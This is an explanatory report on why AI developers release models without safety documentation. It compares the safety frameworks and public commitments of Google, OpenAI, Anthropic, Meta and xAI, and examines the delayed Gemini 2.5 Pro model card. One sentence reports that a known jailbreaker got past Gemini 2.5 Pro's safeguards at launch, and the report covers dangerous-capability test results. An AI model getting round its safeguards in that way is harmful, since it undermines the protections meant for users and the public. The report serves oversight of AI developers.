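# Why AI developers release models without safety documentation, and which of their reasons hold up

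## What developers publish at launch and what they promised

A system card, or model card, is a document in which an AI developer describes what a model can do, which safety tests the developer ran, the results, and the safeguards in place when people use the model. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which build some of the most capable language models, usually publish one when they release a model, but sometimes they publish it weeks later or never. Developers tend to give the same explanations, such as that the release was only an experiment or that only a few partners could use the model. How good these explanations are depends partly on what developers normally publish, what their release labels mean and what they have publicly promised.

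### The documents

Google's *Model Cards*, an introduction for lay readers, dates the model card to a 2018 Google research paper. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), which compares eight release documents, describes the original as a short document accompanying a trained model, with its details, intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. The system card came later, and OpenAI's card for GPT-4 helped to establish it. The word "system" refers to what surrounds the model. The GPT-4 card covers both changes to the model and the product-level measures around it.

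In practice, the distinction between "model card" and "system card" has blurred. Nolan and Kahn (2025) treat the terms as synonyms in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google calls its documents model cards, and Anthropic calls its own system cards. OpenAI mostly uses "system card", though in late 2026 its *Deployment safety* page also listed a "model card" for an image classifier.

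Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is a good example of a short model card. Its eight pages cover the types of training data, the hardware, the products that use the model, benchmark scores, intended uses and known limitations. For ordinary content safety, Google gives only changes from the previous model, such as −10.4% on an automated test of text answers, without the underlying rates. One table covers dangerous capabilities. On cybersecurity, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older test set and none of 13 from a newer one. This triggered an early warning, but Google judged that the model had not reached the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards apply.

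The reasoning behind that table is in a separate framework report. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if a model has them, and a framework report gives one model's results against those rules. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons information (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory part on misalignment, the risk that a model works against its developers' intentions. Samadi argues that the card's verdict is meaningful only alongside this report, and that problems start when the card circulates alone. Other developers put everything in one document. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 is 124 pages long and includes the framework results, and Meta's report on its Muse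 Spark model compares the risk before and after safeguards. A developer that publishes no card may therefore have left out only a summary or the safety record itself, depending on how it organizes its documents.

Google also writes technical reports, which its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025) likens to academic papers on a model's capabilities, limitations and benchmark performance. These overlap with the model card but follow a different schedule. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, dated 16 April 2025, Google planned one technical report per model family, with the 2.5 report to follow once the series was generally available, and further reports on dangerous capabilities at "regular cadences". Whether "the report" on a Google model is out therefore depends on which report is meant.

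When a developer updates an existing model, it may publish an addendum, a short supplement that relies on the earlier card. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, refers readers to the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards for most of the safeguards. Developers also apply one set of results to several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with more parallel computation when answering. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk. Developers also update cards after publication, as OpenAI did with this one on 24 April 2026 to describe the safeguards for outside developers' access.

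### Release stages and access

A release stage is the label a developer gives a release to tell customers how finished it is. Google defines its labels in the most detail. It releases experimental models to gather feedback and may change or withdraw them without notice. A preview is ready for customers to test but may lack features, and Google Cloud says this stage lasts about six months on average. A generally available product, which Google's model pages call "stable", is ready for production use, so businesses can build on it and expect support.

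The meanings of release labels change over time. In documentation from about spring 2025, Google warned that preview models "may not be suitable for production use". By October 2026 it was telling developers that a preview model "may be used for production", usually with billing enabled and at least two weeks' notice before withdrawal. The same page still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro under a preview name, nearly eight months after the February date on its model card. Readers therefore can't infer much from a preview label about how many people depend on the model.

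Readers also can't tell from a stage label who can use a model. In November 2024, Google's *Experimental models* ruled out production use but offered the models to all users of the company's developer interface. Google notes in its launch stages for Maps products that even a generally available product may not be available everywhere. Limited access, which is separate from launch stage, means the developer releases the model only to users it selects, such as vetted partners. Google Cloud's "early access" tier, for example, is open by invitation to a closed group of testers who may have to sign confidentiality terms. A developer can release an experimental model to everyone or a finished model to fifty firms, and a reason for omitting safety documentation from one of these releases may not apply to the other.

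### The public promises

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. xAI was not among them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. In the sixth, the companies promise to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". A report should include the safety evaluations, any serious limitations, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave). Companies may withhold dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to publish.

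The July commitments leave unclear which models they cover. They apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan among the examples of that frontier. "Current" could mean July 2023, in which case even many inexpensive models of 2025 and 2026 qualify. It could also mean the day of each release, in which case a company owes a report only for a model that beats everything on the market, and a rival's launch the week before could remove that obligation. For a second round of companies that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model. Under that version, a company that trails its competitors still owes a report whenever it beats its own best model.

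The G7 governments followed with the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process* dates to 30 October 2023. The code has no list of signatories, but companies and other bodies may endorse it, and Nolan and Kahn count Google among those that did. Its third action calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems", with much the same contents as the White House reports. Unlike the White House wording, it does not include the word "public", so a release to selected partners is harder to exclude. But the code covers only the most advanced systems, calls for measures in proportion to the risk, and does not define "significant".

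Some monitoring began in February 2025, when the OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which collects organisations' reports on how their practices match the code. The first round produced 25 reports. CAIDP's list of the first wave, that April, includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Meta or xAI. Each organisation files one report on itself and may update it annually, according to the OECD as relayed by IEU Monitoring (2025). A company could therefore take part faithfully and still release a model with no card.

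Only the last of the three promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, plainly covers all five developers. The British and South Korean governments announced it at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, names sixteen original signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The commitments define frontier AI more broadly than the White House did, including general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that only equals the most advanced ones is covered.

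In the preamble to the Seoul text, the companies affirm current best practices, including publicly reporting a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. This wording is almost identical to the heading of the White House's sixth commitment. Paragraph VII obliges the companies to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their other commitments, including assessing a model's risks before deployment. Neither passage mentions a separate document for each release, so failing to publish a model card breaches the Seoul text less clearly than failing to assess a model's risks would.

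Paragraph VII also has the only general exception in the three texts. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share the withheld information with trusted actors such as its home government. This exception is a reason to leave particular results out of a document, but it would be a stretch to use it as a reason for publishing no document.

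None of the three texts sets a date for publishing a report on a model. The Seoul signatories did accept a deadline for their safety frameworks, which were due by the next AI summit, in France, so the lack of one for model reports looks less like an oversight. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, nevertheless told Nolan and Kahn that labs whose safety reporting failed to keep pace with their releases were falling short of their voluntary commitments. The stated purposes of the reports support his view. The White House text ties them to users' need to understand the systems they use, and the G7 code calls for reports clear enough for users to interpret a model's output. A report can't help users with either until it is published. The adversarial tests are also supposed to establish whether the model is fit to deploy, so the developer should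 have the results by launch. A report published a month after launch would break none of the three promises as written, but it would serve their purpose poorly.

### Five reasons and four questions

The reasons developers give for a missing or late document come down to five:

1. The release is only experimental or a preview, so the document can wait until the model is generally available.
2. Access is open only to selected users, so there has been no public release to report on.
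3. The model is not at the frontier, and the duty to report covers only models that are.
4. The change is only an update or a variant, and the card for the earlier model still covers it.
5. The report is on its way, which accepts that the developer owes one and disputes only the timing.

The promises leave room for most of these, through words like "significant", "public" and "frontier" that nobody defined tightly. None of the five rests on the grounds in the Seoul exception. To judge them one has to look more closely at each developer and each release, and the same four questions serve every time:

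1. What fact does the reason assert?
2. Do the developer's own rules, as they stood that day, make that fact an exemption?
3. Did the developer treat similar releases alike?
4. What appeared later?

A developer's reason for not publishing a safety report can be true without exempting it from its own commitments. A model may really be a preview, for example, while the developer's framework requires reports for previews too. The release date also matters because developers revise their frameworks. Google published versions of its framework in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025, and it would be unfair to use the September version to either fault or excuse a release from spring 2025.

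Comparing similar releases can show whether a developer applies a reason only when it is convenient. If a company published a card on launch day for one preview but cited the preview stage to explain why the next had none, the stage can't be the whole explanation. The comparison needs care, though, because two releases with the same label may differ in capability or in how many people can use them.

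Later documents show whether a promised report came out, how long it took, and whether its results gave people reason to want it sooner. The dates on these documents can be misleading. Google DeepMind's public index, *Model cards*, lists a "published or updated" date for each card. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, but Google had published a card for the preview on 16 April. A reader who relied on the index alone would date the first card more than two months too late.

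## What each developer's own rules require

All five developers have written a safety framework and revised it since early 2025. The idea dates from 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, the nonprofit that first proposed it. METR counts twelve developers with such a framework.

A framework can require a developer to measure a model's dangerous capabilities, and it can also require the developer to publish what it finds. A developer that has committed only to testing can run every test and release the model without a model card, and still break none of its own rules. Google has been in that position since 2024.

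### Which releases need a test

Google at first had no rule linking tests to releases. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to test its models at intervals during development and aimed to have the whole scheme working by early 2025. The second version, dated 4 February 2025, kept the approach but replaced the intervals with a plan to evaluate "our most powerful frontier models regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional jump in capability.

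There is a sensible argument for testing at intervals. Google sets its tests' alert threshold far enough below the dangerous level that a model should trigger the alert at least one round before it becomes dangerous. If the gap is wide enough, a model released between rounds can't have a dangerous ability that the last round gave no warning of, so it doesn't need its own tests. But this depends on a forecast of how fast models improve, and in version 2.0 Google reserved the option of testing more often if progress outran the forecast. Outsiders also can't tell from the word "regularly" whether a round of tests was due.

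On 22 September 2025, in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google promised "a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". In the current text, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, Google changed "for" to "prior to", which makes clear that the assessment has to come first. Google also added a glossary that defines an external deployment as any release to people or organizations outside the company, so a public preview counts.

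Since at least April 2026, the same glossary has defined a frontier model as one whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". Because the comparison is with Google's own models, a Gemini model that trails OpenAI's best is still a frontier model if it comes close to Google's best. A small, cheap model probably isn't one until it catches up with Google's larger models.

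Google allows one exception, in a footnote to version 3.1. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, provided that an internal governance body finds the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a capability threshold.

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dates from 18 December 2023 and remained in force until 15 April 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2 covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company. It also covers major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the change makes the earlier report out of date. OpenAI tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself), and its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*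 describes two levels of danger, High and Critical. A covered system that reaches High must have safeguards in place before release. These rules also apply to releases that OpenAI calls previews.

OpenAI has since decided to rewrite these rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the plan on 18 August 2026, after a model called Astra had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the text dated back to 2023, and OpenAI's models were now approaching or crossing its thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at Critical under the Preparedness Framework and linked to the framework's April 2025 announcement, so Version 2 still seems to have been in force.

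In addition to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Only the Governance Framework depends on legal compute thresholds, so a model can fall under one document and not the other.

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic gave new models a preliminary check. It ran the full set of dangerous-capability tests only on a model that was notably more capable than the last one to have had them. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which METR (2025) included in a comparison that March, describes catastrophic scenarios. Meta assesses whether a frontier model would make one possible, then stops development, withholds the model or releases it, depending on the answer. The framework in effect requires an assessment but sets no schedule for it.

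xAI's first attempt had a large hole in it. On 20 February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft in which it intended to run a list of tests "before public deployment", but the draft applied only to "future models not currently in development". In a later data disclosure xAI said that training of Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, had begun around September 2024. By the company's own dates, then, Grok 4 was already in development that February, and the draft never applied to it. Most of the pass marks were placeholders too, printed as "X%" with an example beside them. xAI planned an updated version within three months and took six.

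That update, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, applied to xAI's models in general and set pass marks for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. These pass marks imply that xAI would test its models, but it didn't specify which releases had to be tested. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, one contributor criticized the honesty requirement, arguing that lying under pressure has almost nothing to do with the risk of a misaligned model.

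xAI (2025) added a sentence about pre-deployment reviews on 30 December, and xAI (2026) replaced the whole text with one effective from 30 June 2026. In this version the evaluations are "a precondition for release of our models for public use". It is the first time xAI has stated the duty without "intend" or "may", but the wording leaves open what happens before a release to selected partners.

### How much change calls for a new test

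Developers change their models constantly, and nobody expects a full set of weapons tests after every change. The early frameworks set numerical thresholds for retesting, using effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A model trained on the same chips by a more efficient method therefore counts as larger. In version 1.0 of its framework, Google aimed to test "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times the size. Fine-tuning, which is further training after a model has learned from its main body of data, needs a separate time-based interval because it can add abilities without using much computation.

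OpenAI's beta framework called for tests after a doubling of effective compute, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for them after a fourfold increase or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. A model with five times the effective compute of its last tested predecessor would have needed new tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not at Google unless three months of fine-tuning had passed.

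These numbers were less strict than they look. Google only "aimed" to meet its own, and outsiders could rarely check any of them because effective compute depends on figures that developers tend to keep private. Engineers inside a company could still tell whether a model had passed the threshold, but that became harder when Google dropped its multiple in February 2025 and OpenAI did the same two months later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from an advocacy group, credits all five developers with fuller frameworks but criticizes these for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds.

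Google now relies on its judgment to decide whether a later version of a model needs a new assessment. Under version 3.0 of its rules, it reassessed a model if the later version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", explaining that a material change might undermine its earlier grounds for accepting the model's risks. Under version 3.1, a new assessment is necessary only if Google also believes that the change could undermine those grounds.

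Suppose a routine fine-tuning update sharply raises a Gemini model's coding scores. Under version 3.0, that rise was enough to require a new assessment. Under version 3.1, Google may look at the rise, perhaps run a lighter version of its automated tests, and skip the assessment if it concludes that the model is still well short of any threshold. This saves effort on updates that plainly don't change the risk. But Google is then skipping the assessment because of what it expects to find, and the public sees neither that expectation nor the reasons for it.

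Google at least defines when an update counts as a new model. Two versions are the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A model from a new run is therefore new whatever Google names it, and it needs an assessment before anyone outside the company gets access, unless the trusted-tester exception applies. A model with a new number in its name may still be only a version of an old one.

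Under version 2, OpenAI covers updates and distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one) when their capabilities rise unexpectedly. OpenAI can't know whether that has happened without measuring something, so it needs at least a modest test before it can give "this was only an update" as a reason.

xAI has the loosest rule. Since 30 June 2026 it has promised a full risk assessment of its frontier models "at least once a year", and between those it "may also conduct smaller-scale model evaluations" at certain points, one of which is the release of an updated model. The word "may" leaves the choice to xAI. This sits awkwardly with the same document's rule that evaluations must precede public release. The two fit together only if an updated Grok can rely on the evaluations of its predecessor for up to a year.

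### Whether and when the results must come out

None of Google's four frameworks requires it to publish test results. In version 1.0, Google said only that it was exploring how to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached an evaluation threshold. From version 2.0 on, it has said only that it "aims" to tell governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". It might share test designs, results and plans for safeguards, which is roughly what a framework report contains. Google "may also consider" disclosing information to outside organizations.

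On a web page, Google DeepMind tells readers that they can find the full results of its evaluations in its safety reports, with summaries in its model cards. This statement describes Google's practice and carries no date. If Google releases a model and publishes neither document, it departs from that description but does not violate the framework.

OpenAI has gone furthest towards tying publication to launch. Its safety staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and, since version 2 of its framework, a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI planned to release both reports with each new model, as it had done with the Capabilities Reports. The framework itself only promises that OpenAI will publish its results for major deployments, including what it tested and why it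 decided to release, and it allows OpenAI to redact or summarize them to protect safety or trade secrets. Readers of the news coverage could reasonably expect a report with every model, but under the framework OpenAI can still argue that a given launch wasn't major.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic also undertook to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deployed a model, leaving out sensitive details. Version 3.0 of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, centres on two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The fourfold rule and the promise of summaries belong to version 2.2, so any reason Anthropic gave after that February has to be judged by version 3.0. The new version was still the point of reference in July, when the Future of Life Institute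 praised Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed but urged the company to reverse some of the changes it had made in version 3.0.

Meta's 2025 framework gives no date by which the company must publish a model's results.

xAI has moved backwards on paper. In its draft and in both of its later 2025 texts, it listed benchmark results among the things it "may publish", to be shared "with relevant audiences" upon "new major releases". Even this was optional, and a relevant audience need not be the public. In the text effective from June 2026 the list is gone, and xAI promises only that the results of its risk assessments "will be documented". A file on an internal server would satisfy that.

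xAI promises much more on its *Trust & Safety* web page than in its framework. It says there that it publishes "detailed model cards for each of our frontier models", covering limitations and safety evaluations as well as capabilities. This is close to a full duty to publish, though xAI doesn't define a frontier model or say when a card will appear. The promise is also easier to change than a framework, because a company can edit a web page without giving it a new version number or effective date.

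### Where the five reasons find support

An exemption from testing doesn't automatically excuse a missing document. If Google rightly skips the tests for an update, it has no new results to report, and the earlier model card can fairly serve in place of a new one. If it ran the tests anyway, it needs some other reason for withholding the results. Most of the exemptions in the frameworks concern testing, so most of the support they offer for releasing a model without documentation is limited in this way.

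Developers' own rules give very little support for releasing a model without safety documentation because it is a preview. The only clear basis for treating previews differently in Google's rules is in version 2.0, which was in force in spring 2025. Under that version, a model that had reached a dangerous level could become generally available only after a governance body approved its safety case, the argument that safeguards had made the risk acceptable. A footnote defined general availability as "public deployments intended for production use" without significant restrictions on users. Taken literally, this would have let Google offer a dangerous model to the public as a preview before its safety case was approved. But the footnote postponed only that approval, not testing or publication, and in version 3.0 Google extended the review to all external deployments. xAI's draft had a similar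 line about putting safeguards in place before "general availability".

Limited access is a better-supported reason, and its support has grown. Since April 2026 Google has had its exception for trusted testers, and since June 2026 xAI has required evaluations only before public use or wider deployment. Even before that, both companies treated the size of the audience as relevant to risk. Under version 3.0 Google could consider that "small scale and private deployments" may be less dangerous than public ones, and xAI has always reserved the right to give trusted parties functions it withholds from everyone else. xAI presents this as a way of reducing risk, though, which is a reason to release a model narrowly but hardly a reason to say nothing about it. OpenAI's version 2 covers external release in general, with no exception for small groups.

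Every developer limits its framework to frontier models in some way, so the claim that a model is not at the frontier has some basis in each developer's rules. But the rules define the frontier differently. Google compares a model with Google's other models, while Meta compares it with the most advanced models from any developer. A developer that says its model isn't a frontier model because a rival has a better one may therefore be right under Meta's definition and wrong under Google's. Google also allows a quick capability check on models below the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment, so it evidently doesn't assume that such models can skip one.

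Of the five reasons, the one about updates has the most detailed support, because every framework with a trigger for new tests also implies that some changes are too small to need them. Anthropic's version 2.2 was the easiest to apply because it set two numerical thresholds. Under Google's version 3.1 and xAI's 2026 text, the developer decides whether an update needs new tests, so outsiders have to rely on how it treated comparable updates.

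No framework lists "the report will come later" as an exemption. Google, xAI and Meta don't need one, because they have no deadline for publishing a report. OpenAI and Anthropic (under version 2.2) tied publication to the release itself, so a delay is harder for them to defend. The excuse is also weaker when a developer's own rules require it to assess a model before release, as Google's have since April 2026. The results then exist on launch day, and only writing and reviewing the document can still take time.

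The versions in force since early 2025 compare as follows.

| Developer | Version | What triggers testing | What triggers publication | Stated exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Beta, 18 December 2023 | Doubling of effective compute, or another real change in capability | Launch, as a matter of practice | None among the five reasons |
| OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 | External release of a frontier model; major changes in use; updates with unexpected gains | Major deployments | Redaction for safety or trade secrets |
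| Google | 1.0, 17 May 2024 | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Nothing | None |
| Google | 2.0, 4 February 2025 | "Regularly", for the most powerful models | Nothing; aims to tell governments of unmitigated risks | Safety-case approval only before general availability |
| Google | 3.0, 22 September 2025 | First external deployment; later versions with material gains | As in 2.0 | Steps that an earlier assessment still covers |
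| Google | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Before first external deployment; later versions if gains also undermine the earlier risk judgment | As in 2.0 | Low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers |
| Anthropic | 2.2, 14 May 2025; rewritten as 3.0, 24 February 2026 | In 2.2, fourfold effective compute or six months of fine-tuning | In 2.2, deployment of a model; 3.0 introduces Risk Reports | In 2.2, models below the trigger; sensitive details |
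| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Assessment of frontier models against threat scenarios, with no schedule | No date set | Models short of the frontier |
| xAI | Draft, 20 February 2025 | Public deployment (an intention) | "May publish" on major releases | Models already in development |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | Pass marks for deployment | "May publish" on major releases | Redaction for safety, security or intellectual property |
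| xAI | 30 December 2025 | Pre-deployment review | "May publish" on major releases | As in August |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | Yearly assessment; evaluation before public release; optional for updates | Nothing; results "documented" | None named, but the duty attaches to public use |

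## The release is only experimental or a preview

Google gave this reason in April 2025, when reporters asked why its newest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no model card nine days after its release. On 3 April, the news site TechCrunch reported an explanation from Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, that the company had not published a card "because it considers the model to be an 'experimental' release". The quotation appears in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline of the affair by the activist group PauseAI. Doshi also discussed the experimental launch on a company podcast, Google AI's *Launching Gemini 2.5*.

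### The case for waiting

A developer's own tests miss things because staff write most of the prompts in advance, and people outside the company soon try things the staff never thought of. thezvi reports in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* that Pliny the Liberator, who is well known for breaking AI safeguards, got past Gemini 2.5 Pro's safeguards "on the spot".

The developer then changes the model in response to what users report. In May Google replaced the March version with one that made fewer errors in function calling (the model's use of outside software), a change that Google attributed to developers' feedback in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*. It automatically sent developers' requests for the March version to the May one. In June Google changed the style and structure of the model's answers, also after feedback. A model card describes one version of a model, so a card written for the launch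 would have described a version that was replaced within six weeks.

On this view, a developer should write the model card once, when the model has stopped changing. An early card takes up staff time, and readers may mistake its old figures for current ones.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the model changes between versions. Google later published results for both versions side by side, in the card it updated on 9 May 2025:

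| Measure | March version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 18.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 70.4% | 75.6% |
| Violations of content rules in text, against Gemini 1.5 Pro | −7.0% | −8.6% |
| Following instructions while staying safe, against Gemini 1.5 Pro | +4.3% | +10.9% |
| Cybersecurity skills challenges solved | 21 of 48 | 22 of 48 |

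The May version was better than the March version at writing code and following instructions, and slightly worse at mathematics and expert questions, so a March model card would have been out of date on those points. But the two versions performed almost equally on cybersecurity. Google didn't repeat its tests on weapons information, AI research or deception for the May version, because it judged from the March results that the new version was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. If Google could rely on those results for a later model, it could have published them for the model it had actually tested.

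Google also published benchmark scores while the model was still changing. In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) reported 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam and 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. Both scores had fallen slightly by May, and Google published the new ones beside the old. It could have published and updated its safety results in the same way.

Getting feedback is a good reason to release a model early, but it doesn't justify releasing it without a card. People who try an unfinished model benefit more than most from a list of its known faults and the tests it has been through. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. Her comparison is a little unfair to Google, which said it had tested the model before release, but users had to take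 that on trust until the results came out.

Developers can also collect feedback without opening a model to everyone. In its post *Gemini 2.5*, Google said it planned to get feedback from trusted testers on one later addition to the series before releasing it widely.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from launch to the lawmakers' letter

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. In a post, Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, called it the company's most advanced model for complex tasks and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It also topped LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer. The post does not cover safety tests. The model was immediately available to developers in AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, and to subscribers to Gemini Advanced, which cost $19.99 a month in the United States.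 9to5Google reported that Google opened it to all free users of the Gemini app on 29 March, starting with the website.

Nolan and Kahn of Fortune magazine asked Google about the missing card. A Google DeepMind spokesperson first replied on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information, along with model cards, was "forthcoming". Doshi's explanation came out the next day. The two statements are compatible if Google meant to publish after the experimental stage. When Nolan and Kahn's article ran on 9 April, Google still had not published a card or answered their questions about whether the British or American government AI testing institutes had examined the model.

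By the middle of April Google had also moved the model into public preview, with higher usage limits for paying developers, while keeping the experimental version free with lower limits. Both labels referred to the same model. Google confirmed this in a footnote to the May card, saying it was renaming "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". For those weeks, "experimental" and "preview" differed in price and usage limits, not in how finished the model was.

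Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes a six-page card with some information on how Google had built and tested the model. The results on dangerous capabilities were apparently not ready to publish, as Google wrote in the card that a report on them was "coming soon". Google planned to release a fuller technical report when the model became generally available.

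Kevin Bankston, who had already criticized the delay, called the new card "meager". He wrote on X that it lacked key results, such as details of red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into producing dangerous material like instructions for a bioweapon. PauseAI pointed out that Google had not mentioned outside testers. Google's spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

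Google expanded the card quickly. On 28 April, according to PauseAI, it added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. By 9 May the card was 17 pages long and included the dangerous-capability results. Google probably added these results in the April update, because in May it corrected a chart of AI research results that an earlier version must have contained.

The added pages contained the most important news about the model, which was that Google had found Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. A model at the dangerous level would cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still short of that, since it failed most of the hard challenges, but Google thought a revision might get there within the next few months. Google began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. On weapons, the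 model gave accurate and detailed technical answers that might lower some barriers for a poorly resourced attacker, though it couldn't reliably help with every crucial step. Other developers, governments and security teams had good reason to want this information before May, even if millions of chatbot users may not need it.

In June, Google released a further preview and announced that the same version would become the stable one within a couple of weeks. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* dates the preview to 5 June and general availability to 17 June, so Google called the finished model a preview for twelve days. A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the public first got the model. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, wrote that the report came months after the full version, but by Google's dates the gap was under two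 weeks.

On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. In an open letter to its chief executive, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they argued that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not excuse Google from its obligations, because a model that anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to define deployment as public access, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to name the governments and outside organizations that test each model, with dates.

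Google rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was keeping its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the government body Fortune had asked about in April. Google took almost five months to answer a question about who had tested the model, and it still gave no dates. The experimental label can't account for that delay, because the model's stage has no bearing on who tested it.

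The lawmakers wrote in their letter that the card appeared a month after the release, but it appeared after three weeks. PauseAI is more careful in its background document than the letter's tone might suggest. It says Google broke only the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and accuses Google of an explicit violation only for failing to explain what part governments had played.

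### What "experimental" meant for users

Doshi's reason rests on the claim that the release was an experiment, which was partly true. Google changed the model in response to users and did not offer the stability that businesses expect of a finished product.

Calling a release an experiment also suggests that few people will take part, but Google soon gave the model to everyone with the free app. In the launch post, Kavukcuoglu had already promised that within weeks Google would introduce prices allowing "scaled production use", even though its documentation from a few months earlier had ruled out production use for experimental models. Logan Kilpatrick of Google, quoted by thezvi, said this would be the company's first experimental model with billing and higher limits. Low limits had been the main complaint about earlier experimental launches. Google was responding to reasonable demand, but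 the changes made the experimental stage more like an ordinary launch.

The safety framework in force that spring does not support this reason. Google DeepMind's testing rule made no exception for experimental models, and it was meant for models like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was Google's most powerful and was advertised as a "big leap" over the previous generation in coding. The footnote on general availability mattered only for models that had reached a dangerous level, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had not.

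Google also broke none of its own rules by releasing the model without a card, because its framework did not require publication. The release is harder to reconcile with the White House commitments, because Google claimed to lead the industry's benchmarks and made the model available to everyone, and the commitments have no exception for experimental releases. Google could still argue that the commitments set no deadline, but that argument does not depend on the release being experimental.

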